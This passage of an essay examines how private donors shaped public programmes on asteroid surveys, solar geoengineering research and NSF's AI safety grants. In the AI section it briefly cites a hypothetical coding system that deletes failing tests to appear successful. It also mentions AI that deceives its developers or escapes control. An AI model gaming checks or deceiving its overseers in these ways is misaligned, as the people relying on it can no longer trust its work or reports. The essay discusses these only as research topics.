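An effect of that size is plausible, although nobody can measure it. NSF may have taken the extra money from other astronomy projects. A donor who cared only about asteroids should also discount the figure, because the telescope has several purposes. Penn State (2008) listed hazardous asteroids alongside exploding stars, distant objects in the Kuiper Belt beyond Neptune, dark matter and dark energy. The telescope photographs the sky repeatedly with 15-second exposures, and the same images serve all of these subjects.

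The Vera C. Rubin Observatory's many purposes probably helped asteroid research more than they hurt it. The Energy Department paid for the camera because its physicists wanted to study dark energy, and it would have had little reason to fund a telescope built only to find asteroids. Asteroid researchers therefore got to use a telescope that others had mostly paid for.

In about ten hours of test observations, the telescope found 2,104 new asteroids, but only seven were near-Earth objects. The European Space Agency (ESA) expects it to discover tens of thousands of asteroids, according to GPS Daily's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025). Worldwide discoveries of near-Earth objects show no sign yet of a jump. Astronomers found about 10,000 near-Earth asteroids in the three years to November 2025, or some 3,300 a year, while ESA's NEO Coordination Centre counted 2,301 new near-Earth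 objects in roughly the first ten months of 2026.

### Sentinel

The B612 Foundation, a non-profit group in Mill Valley, California, did not want to wait for the government, so in 2012 it announced Sentinel, an infrared telescope that would orbit the Sun on a path like Venus's. The foundation's chief executive, Ed Lu, and chair emeritus, Rusty Schweickart, were both former astronauts. Sentinel would look outwards for six and a half years and find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres, according to IBTimes UK's *Nasa terminates partnership with asteroid-hunting Sentinel satellite mission*. Congress had given NASA the same target in 2005. IBTimes Australia, citing Nature, put the cost of Sentinel at $450 million.

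People in the field took the plan seriously. According to Motherboard's *NASA Has Cut Off the Group That Wants to Save Us*, many had seen Sentinel as the best chance of finding dangerous asteroids. The foundation had hired a company that had worked on the Hubble Space Telescope, and it had tentatively arranged a launch with SpaceX.

NASA supported the mission without paying for it. SpaceNews reported that an agreement signed in May 2012 allowed B612 to use the Deep Space Network, the antennas through which NASA communicates with distant spacecraft. NASA would also help plan the observations and analyse the data. In return, B612 would send its data to the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations from around the world, and would consult NASA before announcing any significant finding. Scientific American valued NASA's help to this private project at roughly $30 million, about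 what Simonyi and Gates had given to Rubin, a public project.

The agreement depended on milestones. According to The Verge Today's *Nasa b612 foundation asteroid contract termination*, these included a critical design review, at which engineers check that a detailed design is ready to build. B612 fell behind, largely because it lacked money. It needed $30 million to $40 million a year to keep Sentinel on track, but Scientific American found that it had raised only $1.6 million in 2013. At that rate, raising the full $450 million would have taken about 280 years.

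After six months of discussions, NASA sent formal notice on 13 August 2015 that it was ending the agreement. A spokesman told SpaceNews that the foundation had "failed to meet agreement milestones". Lu replied that the decision did not change B612's resolve. The B612 Foundation's *B612 Official Statement to NASA Following Canceled Space Agreement Act* stressed the danger from asteroids of 40 to 140 metres, which are smaller than those in NASA's mandate. It cited the object that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908, which it put at 45 metres. B612 never found the money for its Sentinel telescope. It eventually gave up the project and turned to software that finds asteroids in images other telescopes have already taken.

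### NASA builds its own telescope

NASA is now building an infrared space telescope, Near-Earth Object Surveyor (NEO Surveyor), to do much of what B612 had planned. The mission grew out of a proposal called NEOCam. According to NASA OIG's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), it is expected to complete the 2005 mandate within 10 to 12 years of operation. NASA has said the search would take at least 30 years without the telescope.

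NASA formally committed to the NEO Surveyor mission in December 2022, with a development budget of $1.2 billion and a launch deadline of June 2028. Dreier (2022), in *NEO Surveyor is confirmed*, called cancellation after this stage "vanishingly rare". Approval had taken more than 15 years, and the price was roughly double an earlier estimate of between $500 million and $600 million. A news report quoted in Behind the Black's *NASA approves $1.2 billion asteroid-hunting space telescope* attributed a two-year delay from the planned 2026 launch to concerns about NASA's budget.

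The project has kept to its commitments since then, according to GAO's July 2026 review. The mission's lifetime budget is $1,595.1 million, including $1,228.6 million for development. But reserves are low, and managers moved $35 million from the 2026 budget to cover needs in 2025. Faulty detector systems required extra tests and some replacements. A new cold-vacuum chamber for testing the telescope needed more cleaning than planned, and its components did not cool as expected.

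Engineers also found that the telescope might have to observe each object three times instead of twice to track its orbit well enough. If so, it would probably cover less sky in the same time.

NASA has hired SpaceX to launch the telescope for about $100 million. In May 2026, NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gave a launch date of no earlier than September 2027, nine months before the deadline. In late October NASA (2026) was still preparing the spacecraft's sunshade. If the telescope launches on time and works as planned, astronomers should reach the 90 per cent goal in the late 2030s, almost two decades after Congress wanted it. NASA will also have to keep the telescope running beyond the five-year mission that GAO lists.

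### Whether Sentinel delayed NASA's mission

While Sentinel seemed possible, NASA could hope to get an asteroid survey by providing $30 million worth of help instead of paying hundreds of millions for its own. Officials who preferred another mission, such as one to Venus, could have argued that someone else was already dealing with asteroids. Scientific American suggested in 2015 that the end of the agreement might affect NEOCam's chances. Seven weeks after the notice to B612, NASA chose NEOCam as one of five proposals that would each receive $3 million for a year of design work, according to NASA Watch's *B612*.

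NASA had opened that competition in November 2014, before its final discussions with B612, so the timing is weak evidence that Sentinel had held NEOCam back. NEOCam's record before and after Sentinel is better evidence. Its team had proposed it in 2006 and 2010, before Sentinel existed, and NASA declined to fly it both times. In January 2017, when Sentinel was no longer a factor, NASA again chose other missions, Lucy and Psyche, though it gave NEOCam more money for development. The mission moved forward only after NASA announced in 2019 that it would build an asteroid telescope as part of planetary defence, where it no longer had to compete with scientific missions. Sentinel may have weakened the case for NEOCam between 2012 and 2015, but competition from other scientific missions seems to have been the larger obstacle.

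Others think Sentinel helped. In *NASA Cancels B612 Sentinel Agreement and Then Picks JPL NEOCam*, the editor of the blog NASA Watch credited Sentinel's team with having first "pushed the envelope on this whole idea". A reader objected that NEOCam was older and that NASA had already funded some of its technical development after the 2010 competition. The reader was right about the order, so Sentinel cannot have given NASA the idea. B612's astronauts may still have made the danger better known to the public and Congress, but there is no good measure of their influence.

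Asteroid searches were popular for other reasons too. In a Pew survey in 2023, 60 per cent of respondents wanted NASA to make monitoring asteroids a top priority, a larger share than for any other task. At the end of 2024, astronomers discovered an asteroid whose estimated chance of hitting Earth in 2032 briefly exceeded 1 per cent. *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* describes how the discovery renewed lawmakers' interest. By then NASA had already committed to NEO Surveyor.

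Sentinel probably neither hastened nor delayed NASA's mission by much. The delay from NASA's own budget is easier to establish, and it alone set the mission back two years.

### Paying for a part or the whole

| | Rubin Observatory | Sentinel | NEO Surveyor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | In development from 2000 | Announced in 2012 | First proposed in 2006, as NEOCam |
| Early cost estimate | Nearly $400 million | $450 million | $500–600 million |
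| Later cost | About $740 million in public money | Never built | $1.2 billion for development |
| Who pays | Mainly NSF and the Energy Department; $30 million from Simonyi and Gates for mirrors | Private donors, with help in kind from NASA | NASA |
| Status in late 2026 | Operating | Abandoned | Under construction |

Simonyi and Gates could give $30 million and get finished mirrors for the Rubin telescope. The same gift to Sentinel would have covered a fifteenth of the spacecraft's cost and been useless unless others paid the rest. Each potential donor's decision therefore depended on the others, and few were willing to go first with a large sum. Rubin's donors also relied on others to complete the project, but astronomers already wanted the telescope and two agencies had reasons to pay for it.

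Government backing mattered again when costs rose. NASA's estimate for NEO Surveyor doubled, and the public cost of Rubin far exceeded the original price of the whole project. The agencies could ask Congress for more money, an option B612 didn't have. B612's estimate of $450 million may well have been too low, although its spacecraft was a different design and a private project might have been cheaper to run.

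The comparison is somewhat unfair to B612. Rubin's donors backed a project that was already likely to succeed, so the government might have built it without them. In 2012 NASA had no approved mission that could meet the 2005 mandate, and a completed Sentinel would have filled a gap that was otherwise going to last at least 15 years. A donor could reasonably accept a high risk of failure for that. But B612 raised $1.6 million in a year for a $450 million telescope, which left it almost no chance of success. A less expensive project would have suited its means better.

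It could, for example, have paid for work on a difficult component of NEOCam, as Simonyi and Gates had done for Rubin. The infrared detectors would have been an obvious choice. NASA was already funding some technical development for NEOCam, so private money might have replaced some of that funding. But with enough extra testing, the team might have found some of the detector problems before they started taking time from the mission's schedule.

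Private money also supported NEO Surveyor through lobbying. The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group funded by members and donors, made the telescope one of its top priorities in the years before NASA approved it. Dreier works for the society, so he is not a neutral judge of how much that helped. But lobbying costs far less than a spacecraft, and the society aimed it at the budget decisions that had held the mission back.

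## Research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight

Some opponents of solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight back into space, want governments to stop funding its development altogether. Donors supported research on it when most public agencies did not. By the end of 2025 the world had spent $267 million on the field, according to SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026), an analysis by a non-profit information site. Philanthropists had provided 38 per cent, governments 33 per cent and investors 29 per cent.

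### Two proposals and the objections to studying them

Scientists have studied stratospheric aerosol injection more than any other proposal. Aircraft would release fine particles, or a gas that turns into them, about 20 kilometres up. Large volcanic eruptions do this naturally, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found substantial evidence that the method could cool the whole planet, based partly on eruptions like this, in their report *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021). It is much less certain how much cooling a given quantity of particles would produce and how regional weather would change.

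In marine cloud brightening, ships or coastal stations would spray tiny droplets of seawater into low clouds. The salt gives water vapour more particles to condense on, so the cloud's water forms more, smaller droplets, which reflect more light. Ship exhaust already leaves bright tracks in clouds this way. But the key processes are too small for global climate models to include directly, and scientists do not know where the method would work or how well.

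Both methods would leave carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans would keep acidifying. The National Academies also warned of possible damage to the ozone layer and changes to the Indian monsoon. Because particles stay in the stratosphere for only about a year, someone would have to keep replacing them. Suppose the particles offset 1°C of warming that would otherwise have built up over 50 years, or 0.2°C a decade. If spraying stopped and that warming returned in ten years, temperatures would rise five times as fast, leaving people and ecosystems much less time to adapt.

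These are reasons to be wary of deploying the technology, but they could equally be reasons to study it. The objection to research is that it may make deployment more likely. Politicians could use promising results as an excuse to delay cutting emissions, and a large programme would create a community of scientists with an interest in going further. The National Academies accepted that both dangers were real but still recommended a research programme.

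### Gates's fund and Harvard's balloon

For years many scientists considered solar geoengineering a taboo subject. That began to change in 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay on its risks and benefits. Soon afterwards Bill Gates started paying for research through the Fund for Innovative Climate and Energy Research, run by the climate scientists David Keith and Ken Caldeira. In a 2010 talk, Gates called solar geoengineering "an insurance policy" (Sanborn and Sapinski, 2026, *Who Funds and Who Pays*). Sanborn and Sapinski published their study with the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German organisation that wants funding for the field to end. SRM360 puts Gates's total contribution at $9.7 million.

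Gates was also among the donors to a solar geoengineering programme that opened in 2017 at Harvard, where Keith was then a professor. Its best-known project was SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment. The team wanted to send up a balloon, release at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust, and fly back through the plume to measure how the particles behaved. It planned a first flight from northern Sweden in 2021 to test the equipment without releasing particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without a launch.

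A month later the University of Washington began spraying salt water from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study the droplets that cloud brightening would need. It had private funding and worked with SilverLining, a non-profit that promotes this kind of research. City officials, who had not known about the experiment in advance, stopped it. The researchers had hoped to continue for months but ran their equipment for 20 minutes in total, according to Scientific American's *Canceled Experiment to Block the Sun Won’t Stop Rich Donors from Trying*.

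These failures did not put off donors. The Simons Foundation, which had not paid for the Alameda test, told Scientific American that its plans were unaffected. Quadrature Climate Foundation, which the founders of an investment firm set up in 2019, gave the University of Chicago $5 million over three years for research on sulphate particles. Keith had moved there from Harvard. The amounts below come from SRM360's totals, in millions of dollars.

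| Funder | Up to 2025 | Committed from 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors in Stardust Solutions, a company | 75.0 | None known | 75.0 |
| UK government | 14.9 | 49.3 | 64.2 |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | 15.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Simons Foundation | 20.6 | 29.4 | 50.0 |
| US government | 26.1 | 0.4 | 26.5 |
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 15.7 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

Estimates of spending in this field are rough. Sanborn and Sapinski found $128 million between 2020 and 2025, while SRM360 found $214 million for 2021 to 2025 alone. More than half of the payments Sanborn and Sapinski identified had no published value, and they think the real total is at least three times what they could count. They also count over $55 million of British funding in 2025, when the government announced it, whereas SRM360 spreads most of it over later years.

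### SilverLining and the American research line

In 2012 several US agencies asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on geoengineering. The National Research Council's *Climate Intervention* (2015) lists its sponsors as the Energy Department, NASA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, one of the Academy's own funds and "the intelligence community". Fox News' *CIA wants to control the weather, climate change* (2015) reports that an Academy spokesman identified the last sponsor as the CIA. The headline goes well beyond the evidence, since the study only reviewed published science and one of the committee's worries, that a single country might act alone, is an obvious subject for an intelligence agency.

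No foundation sponsored this first study, but people who had handled Gates's money took part. Caldeira was one of 16 committee members, and Keith was one of ten reviewers. The committee also included Raymond Pierrehumbert, a physicist who strongly opposes developing the technology. The committee recommended more research but advised against deployment.

Congress first funded this research in December 2019. It set aside at least $4 million for NOAA to study the stratosphere, including proposals to inject material into it (MIT Technology Review, *The US government will begin to fund geoengineering research*, 2019). The American Institute of Physics quotes an instruction to fund modelling, assessments and, "as possible, initial observations". Talati, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in *A Small Provision in the FY20 Spending Package* (2020) that the item deserved much more scrutiny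 than a $1.4 trillion spending package had allowed.

That same week, Congressman Jerry McNerney of California introduced a bill to give NOAA a formal programme. SilverLining had worked on it with him, according to Grist's *The climate policy milestone that was buried in the 2020 budget*. Kelly Wanser, who runs SilverLining, told Grist that a government might study the technology because it could help, or to disprove another country's mistaken belief that it would. The bill never became law. SilverLining's role in securing the $4 million is harder to establish, but it probably had some influence, because it was one of very few groups asking Congress for such research.

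NOAA's budget for this research had grown to $9.5 million by fiscal year 2023, according to AIP. NOAA describes it as baseline research on the atmosphere and says it has no plans to conduct intervention experiments. Some of the research would help climate scientists with no interest in geoengineering, since Congress also wanted to know what aircraft and rockets add to the stratosphere.

The MacArthur, BAND, Christopher Reynolds and V. Kann Rasmussen foundations helped pay for the 2021 National Academies report. The National Academies list them as sponsors alongside the Energy Department, NASA and NOAA, which had also sponsored the 2015 study. The committee recommended spending $100–200 million on research over five years, and an additional sum of about a fifth of that on oversight and public engagement. SilverLining's *NASEM Recommends a Federal Research Program on Climate Intervention* praised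 the committee and called for a programme across several agencies.

No programme on that scale followed. Five years of funding at NOAA's 2023 level would total $47.5 million, less than half the committee's lower figure. Congress required a research plan from the White House, whose Office of Science and Technology Policy produced the *Congressionally Mandated Research Plan and an Initial Research Governance Framework* (2023). But the White House said in a separate statement that it had no plans for a comprehensive programme. When E&E News asked nearly two dozen members of Congress what should happen next, many had not heard of the issue.

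Political opposition has since grown. In 2024 Tennessee banned the release of substances to alter the weather or sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Many supporters of these laws believe, wrongly, that the trails behind aircraft are evidence of secret spraying. The laws do not restrict computer modelling but would stop outdoor tests by universities as well as companies. The federal government has publicly committed less than $400,000 to the field from 2026 onwards.

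### ARIA's programme and its rules

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which follows the ARPA model and also funds work on AI safety, now has the largest public programme. Ilan Gur, its founding chief executive, told Gilliam (2025), in *An Oral History Interview with ARIA CEO Ilan Gur*, that a subject must be very important and underexplored relative to its importance. This test is close to the question about counterfactual impact that Matheny found missing from Heilmeier's list. A donor who funds a subject generously could therefore weaken the case for such an agency to fund it.

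Exploring Climate Cooling, led by programme director Mark Symes, has a budget of £56.8 million. ARIA announced the programme's first 21 projects in May 2025, and SRM360's *UK’s ARIA Announces £45m Funding for 21 “Climate Cooling” Research Projects* lists what each would receive. The totals by project type are as follows.

| Type of project | Number | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects with outdoor experiments | 5 | £24.5 million | 54% |
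| Outdoor monitoring | 4 | £9.8 million | 22% |
| Modelling | 7 | £8.4 million | 18% |
| Governance and ethics | 5 | £2.8 million | 6% |

Catriona McKinnon, a political theorist at Exeter, thinks the last category is far too small and leaves out basic questions of justice, security and law. It does look small next to the one-fifth share the National Academies suggested, but their figure also covered public engagement, which ARIA partly pays for within the experimental projects.

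ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* sets out what a team must do before it tests anything outdoors:

- The effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and the team may not release anything toxic.
- The team has to consult people near the site and let them help design the experiment. If local support is too weak, ARIA puts the experiment on hold.
- Independent experts assess the environmental and legal risks, and the team publishes their findings.
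- An Oversight Committee of outside specialists reviews the plan and recommends that ARIA approve it, send it back or refuse the money.
- ARIA's chief executive, who answers to Parliament, makes the final decision and must explain any departure from the committee's advice.

The committee's obvious weakness is that it cannot veto an experiment. But its members may criticise a decision in public, and ARIA must publish their recommendation before work starts. One member is Talati, who had complained about the lack of debate over NOAA's $4 million. The rules seem to reflect what went wrong in Sweden and Alameda, where local people or officials learned of the plans too late to shape them.

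Progress has been slow. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* reports that the first outdoor experiment began in January 2026 in northern Canada, where a team pumps seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it. SRM360 does not count this as solar geoengineering. In Britain, researchers hope to use electrodes on small drones to charge a patch of fog in winter 2027, and a separate team will not spray seawater before 2028. Another project will use a glider, instead of the balloon originally planned, to carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere in a container, expose it there, and bring all of it back. ARIA's stratospheric test is therefore more cautious than SCoPEx, which would have released its dust.

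### Companies enter the field

Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company, has raised $75 million, more than a quarter of all the money the field had received by the end of 2025. It is developing particles and the means to disperse them, and hopes governments will become its customers. Awz Ventures, a firm with ties to defence agencies, invested $15 million in 2023, and a much larger round followed in 2025. In 2022, a smaller American company, Make Sunsets, released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without asking permission, which prompted the Mexican government to announce a ban.

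A company that sells cooling has a reason to play down the side effects, and trade secrets would make its claims harder for outsiders to check. ARIA requires its teams to publish their experimental data and to let anyone use their patents for research for free. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that states as well as companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage while regulation lags behind.

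### A ban on development, or open public research

In 2022 a group of academics called for an international non-use agreement, and hundreds of researchers signed the call. Under the agreement, governments would stop funding the development of the technology, ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents and promise never to deploy it, but climate research in general could continue. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes this as a call to end public funding for research, which is a little broader than the actual proposal.

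Its supporters argue that the world has no fair way to decide on a global temperature, so rich countries would end up deciding for everyone. Over 99 per cent of the funding has come from the Global North, which lends their argument some support. Mike Hulme, a geographer at Cambridge, told SRM360 that small tests cannot show whether the technology is safe, because many harms would appear only after large-scale use. Pierrehumbert objects to ARIA's programme in particular. He fears that better engineering will help unscrupulous governments deploy the technology, and that Britain's good reputation will encourage others to fund it with fewer safeguards.

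The programme's defenders reply that ignorance is also dangerous. In ARIA's *A note on the announcement of Exploring Climate Cooling R&D Creators* (2025), the Oversight Committee argued that even a decision to ban these methods should be based on as much information as possible. A government that never wants to use the technology may still need to know how another country's spraying would affect its own rainfall. If public agencies withdrew, Stardust would still have its $75 million, and a company would hold more of the expertise.

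This last argument is good but incomplete, because a non-use agreement would also restrict companies. The argument is strongest if many governments refuse to sign, or sign but do not enforce the rules, which seems likely. In three two-day simulations funded by ARIA, 35 academics, officials and campaigners played governments and other parties negotiating over stratospheric injection. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that they failed each time to agree on a framework. A treaty banning development would presumably be hard to negotiate too.

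The simulations also raise a problem for ARIA, because the players often ignored the scientists, especially early on, and some used the blurred line between research and deployment to protect their own country's experiments. Symes concedes that "evidence alone will not resolve political disagreement". Better science may therefore improve the decision less than its supporters hope. Still, openly published research lets countries without their own programmes check what others claim, which seems reason enough to prefer it to private research. The case is much stronger for modelling and monitoring than for engineering work that would make deployment easier.

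### What the private money changed

Donors did not create the British programme, as far as the record shows. British research councils had funded solar geoengineering since about 2010, including a project called SPICE that planned to spray water from a balloon through a kilometre-long hose. Matthew Watson of Bristol led SPICE, and Hugh Hunt of Cambridge worked on it. ARIA has since given Watson's team £4.3 million and Hunt's £5.5 million, so earlier public money helped to train some of the people ARIA now funds. Australia had its own reason to study cloud brightening, which might protect the Great Barrier Reef, and spent $22.6 million of public money on it.

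The American programme owes more to private groups. SilverLining helped draft the NOAA bill, and foundations helped pay for the 2021 report. But federal agencies had sponsored the 2015 study without them, so officials were already interested. Donors can plausibly claim credit for, at most, part of a research line that reached $9.5 million a year and then lost political support.

Private money did more to keep the field going between these public efforts. *Funding for solar geoengineering from 2008 to 2018*, an analysis from Harvard's Salata Institute, found that government funding peaked in 2014 and then fell, while private funding rose from 2016, largely because of Harvard's own programme and a Carnegie initiative on governance. The German Environment Agency's *The Research & Funding Landscape of Solar Radiation Modification (SRM)* concludes that philanthropy was the main source of funding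 for many years. The Harvard analysis found, however, that governments provided most of the money in Europe and Asia.

The Degrees Initiative is the best example of seed funding, though a small one. In 2018 this non-profit group, then under another name, started a fund for scientists in developing countries who wanted to model how reflecting sunlight would affect their own regions. SilverLining's *Summary* of the 2021 report notes that SilverLining had supported this fund and that the National Academies thought such work deserved more investment. After donors had paid for the early work and helped to build the organisation, ARIA, a public agency, gave it £2 million in 2025. This was under 5 per cent of what ARIA awarded that May.

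Private funding may also have provoked opposition that held governments back. It gave critics a good argument. Sanborn and Sapinski report that more than half of the foundations and investment firms in the field got their money from technology, and they suspect that these donors want to protect their fortunes from rapid cuts in emissions. But the origin of a fortune is weak evidence of its owner's motives, and SRM360 found no sign that fossil fuel interests, which have the most to gain from delay, were funding any of this work.

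Opponents have mostly mobilised against outdoor tests, whether the funding was public or private. The SPICE team cancelled its test in 2012, amid protests and after two people connected with the project had applied for a patent. Private ownership caused trouble there even though the government was paying. SCoPEx and Alameda probably made later field experiments harder to approve. But indifference in Congress is a better explanation for the small US federal budget, since lawmakers who had never heard of solar geoengineering are unlikely to have rejected a larger programme because of Bill Gates.

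Donors are now trying more openly to shape what governments do. The Salata Institute's *Solar Geoengineering Landscape Analysis* (2024) advised the Rockefeller Foundation to cultivate or seed a group that would push for more research. Nearly all the money for existing advocacy and awareness groups is private, according to Sanborn and Sapinski. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, September 2026) lists 45 research activities, partly because governments may not know what to fund or in what order. In October, Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, brought more than 250 people to Reykjavik for a closed meeting on intervening in the climate.

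A research plan of this kind can save an agency much work, and officials can still reject it. The arrangement is harder to defend when the same few donors pay for the plan, the scientists who would carry it out, and the groups lobbying for it, because officials then hear one view from several apparently separate sources. Donors could reduce that problem by also funding critics, and by giving researchers in poorer countries money without deciding what they study.

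## The National Science Foundation's AI safety programme with Open Philanthropy

In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for research on AI safety, the same amount George Soros gave the agency in the 1990s to help start a foundation for joint research with former Soviet scientists. Open Philanthropy classed its grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". NSF would add its own money and fund researchers through a new programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES). The third partner was Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. NSF chose mainly projects about robots, vehicles and other machines, and only a few about the large language models behind chatbots.

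### What NSF asked for

A learning-enabled system is any system with a component that has learned from data, such as a car that has learned to recognise pedestrians from pictures. In February 2023, NSF published a call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, under which it planned to spend $20 million over two fiscal years on about nine awards a year. A "Foundation" project could receive up to $800,000 over three years. A "Synergy" project could receive up to $1.5 million over four years, but had to include experiments on a real system.

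Developers usually judge these systems on a fixed set of test cases, which gives little assurance about conditions the tests never covered. NSF wanted research on several kinds of safety that such tests miss:

- robustness to rare and extreme events
- reliable behaviour under uncertainty, in unfamiliar settings, or when people make mistakes
- monitoring that notices when a system meets something nobody anticipated
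- methods for inspecting a trained model's internal logic and finding faults that outside tests would not reveal

NSF ruled out research that would make systems safer only as a side effect of making them more accurate. It also ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries.

Applicants had to say in plain English what safety meant for the whole system, not just its learned part. They also had to list the conditions under which the system would be safe, offer a way to check this, and plan realistic tests. For a delivery robot, a suitable claim might be that it never hits a pedestrian, provided nobody runs at it faster than a sprinter and mud does not cover the camera. Reviewers judged each of these parts as well as NSF's usual criteria, scientific merit and benefit to society.

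Much of this language was familiar from AI safety research. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 agenda by Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues, divided the subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider systems around AI. NSF's call covered the first two thoroughly but addressed alignment mainly through one phrase in a list of undesirable behaviours, "competently achieving unintended objectives". For example, a coding system meant to repair a program might learn to delete the tests that the program fails. NSF did not mention systems that deceive their developers or become too capable for people to control, two of the dangers that had drawn Open Philanthropy to the subject.

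The emphasis on rigorous guarantees also has supporters among people who worry about those dangers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and others, proposes that developers of advanced AI write down a model of the world and a definition of harm, then produce evidence as strong as a proof that the system will not cause that harm.

### What the donor could do

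As with the Gates and Soros gifts, the donor had its best chance to shape the programme before NSF published the call. NSF wrote that the programme built on the partners' "joint goals", but there is no public account of which partner suggested what. From then on the call gave the donors a small role:

- They could observe the review and see the proposals, the panels' summaries, and the reviews without the reviewers' names.
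- NSF would share the funded projects' annual and final reports with them.
- Researchers had to acknowledge the partners' support in their publications.
- Employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could not take part in a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support.

NSF picked the reviewers and made every award. It published a single call for both rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. The first winners were public by mid-December 2023, about five weeks before the second deadline, so Open Philanthropy had little time to ask NSF to reword the call if it disliked the results.

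The Gates Foundation had accepted similar terms, except that NSF officials could put applicants in touch with the foundation. The SLES call did not provide for such introductions, but Open Philanthropy's staff would have read the rejected proposals and could have used them to find others to fund.

### What NSF funded

NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects in the first round, Mallon reported in December 2023 (*GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). This was slightly more money and two more projects than the agency had planned. NSF published a short summary of each project, so the projects can be sorted by subject.

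| Main subject | Projects | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Control of robots, aircraft and power systems | 4 | Princeton; Illinois and South Carolina; Pennsylvania and Berkeley; Virginia Tech and Berkeley |
| Testing and verifying autonomous vehicles and similar systems | 2 | Virginia; Nebraska and Augusta |
| Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error | 2 | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
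| Generative AI, including language models | 2 | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois |
| General machine learning | 1 | Wisconsin |

The categories overlap. The second Pennsylvania project, for instance, combines reinforcement learning with robotics. But only two of the 11 projects deal mainly with the kind of AI that most worried Open Philanthropy.

Several of the 11 project summaries focus on robustness or monitoring. The Virginia team generates rare but realistic road situations that make self-driving software fail, then improves the software. The Wisconsin team wants to detect data unlike anything the system has seen. Princeton researchers are building a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when the robot is about to do something unsafe. None of the summaries describes a project mainly about inspecting a model's internal logic, although NSF had asked for such work. The UCLA and Illinois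 team mentions aligning AI with human values as one expected benefit of checking what generative models produce.

The second round seems to have been somewhat more varied. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) describes an $800,000 award to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at Illinois for monitoring and certifying foundation models, large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many uses. Twenty-one funded researchers gave short talks at a meeting in Philadelphia in February 2025. About nine of them came from projects outside the first 11, judging by the agenda, *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, from Penn Engineering's ASSET Center. Several of these talks were again about vehicles, robots and control. Two were closer to alignment. Daniel Brown of Utah spoke on guarantees for systems that have to learn what to aim for, and Sandhya Saisubramanian of Oregon State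 spoke on matching a system's behaviour to human norms.

### Why control engineers did well

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of the Philadelphia meeting, confirms that most SLES investigators came from three neighbouring fields: control theory, the mathematics of steering machines; the study of cyber-physical systems, in which software runs physical equipment; and formal methods, which use logic to prove that a program does what its designers specified. The report also explains that NSF started the programme because of the need for safe robots and other autonomous machines. NSF and Open Philanthropy therefore had overlapping but different reasons for wanting it.

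The call itself favoured these fields, whatever the reviewers preferred. A control engineer can define safety exactly. In one of the report's examples, safety means that a small four-rotor drone does not hit the ceiling, which can be written as a limit on its height. No one has a comparably exact definition of a harmless chatbot answer, because whether an answer does harm depends on who asked and why. An applicant who studied language models would therefore have found it much harder to fill in the required sections on assumptions, guarantees and validation.

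The organisers knew that they had invited a narrow group of specialists in language models and machine learning theory. The participants proposed a broader programme that would also include research on how people interact with AI. One of the four working groups discussed attacks and defences, a subject NSF had excluded from SLES. Its members thought researchers had paid too little attention to tampering with the training data of robots and AI agents. The list of participants includes six NSF officials but nobody from Open Philanthropy.

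The participants argued that government should pay for AI safety research because companies struggle to profit from it. Most of the participants were academics who stood to receive such money. The largest AI companies do employ safety researchers, but the argument is stronger for general methods that every company could use and none could charge for.

The researchers acknowledged the limits of their methods. Proofs that cover the worst case become too slow for large networks, and strong guarantees for language models are difficult to achieve in practice. It is easier to show that a system is safe with a certain probability, but this depends on assumptions about the situations the system will face and may overlook rare events. Overlooking them is a serious weakness for a funder concerned with catastrophes, which are rare almost by definition.

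### Three projects

The Nebraska and Augusta project shows how such a probability works. Ordinary verification asks whether any allowed input can make a neural network do something unsafe. For a network that has to cope with noisy sensors, the answer is often yes, which does not tell an engineer much. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, describes a way to calculate how likely failure is. It represents the possible inputs as a central value *c* plus random variations *α* in certain directions, the columns of a matrix *V*:

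x = c + Vα, where α follows a normal distribution and Cα ≤ d

The inequality limits which variations are possible. As the set of inputs passes through the network, the software splits it into pieces and adds inequalities that describe each piece. It then adds up the probabilities of the pieces that lead to an unsafe output.

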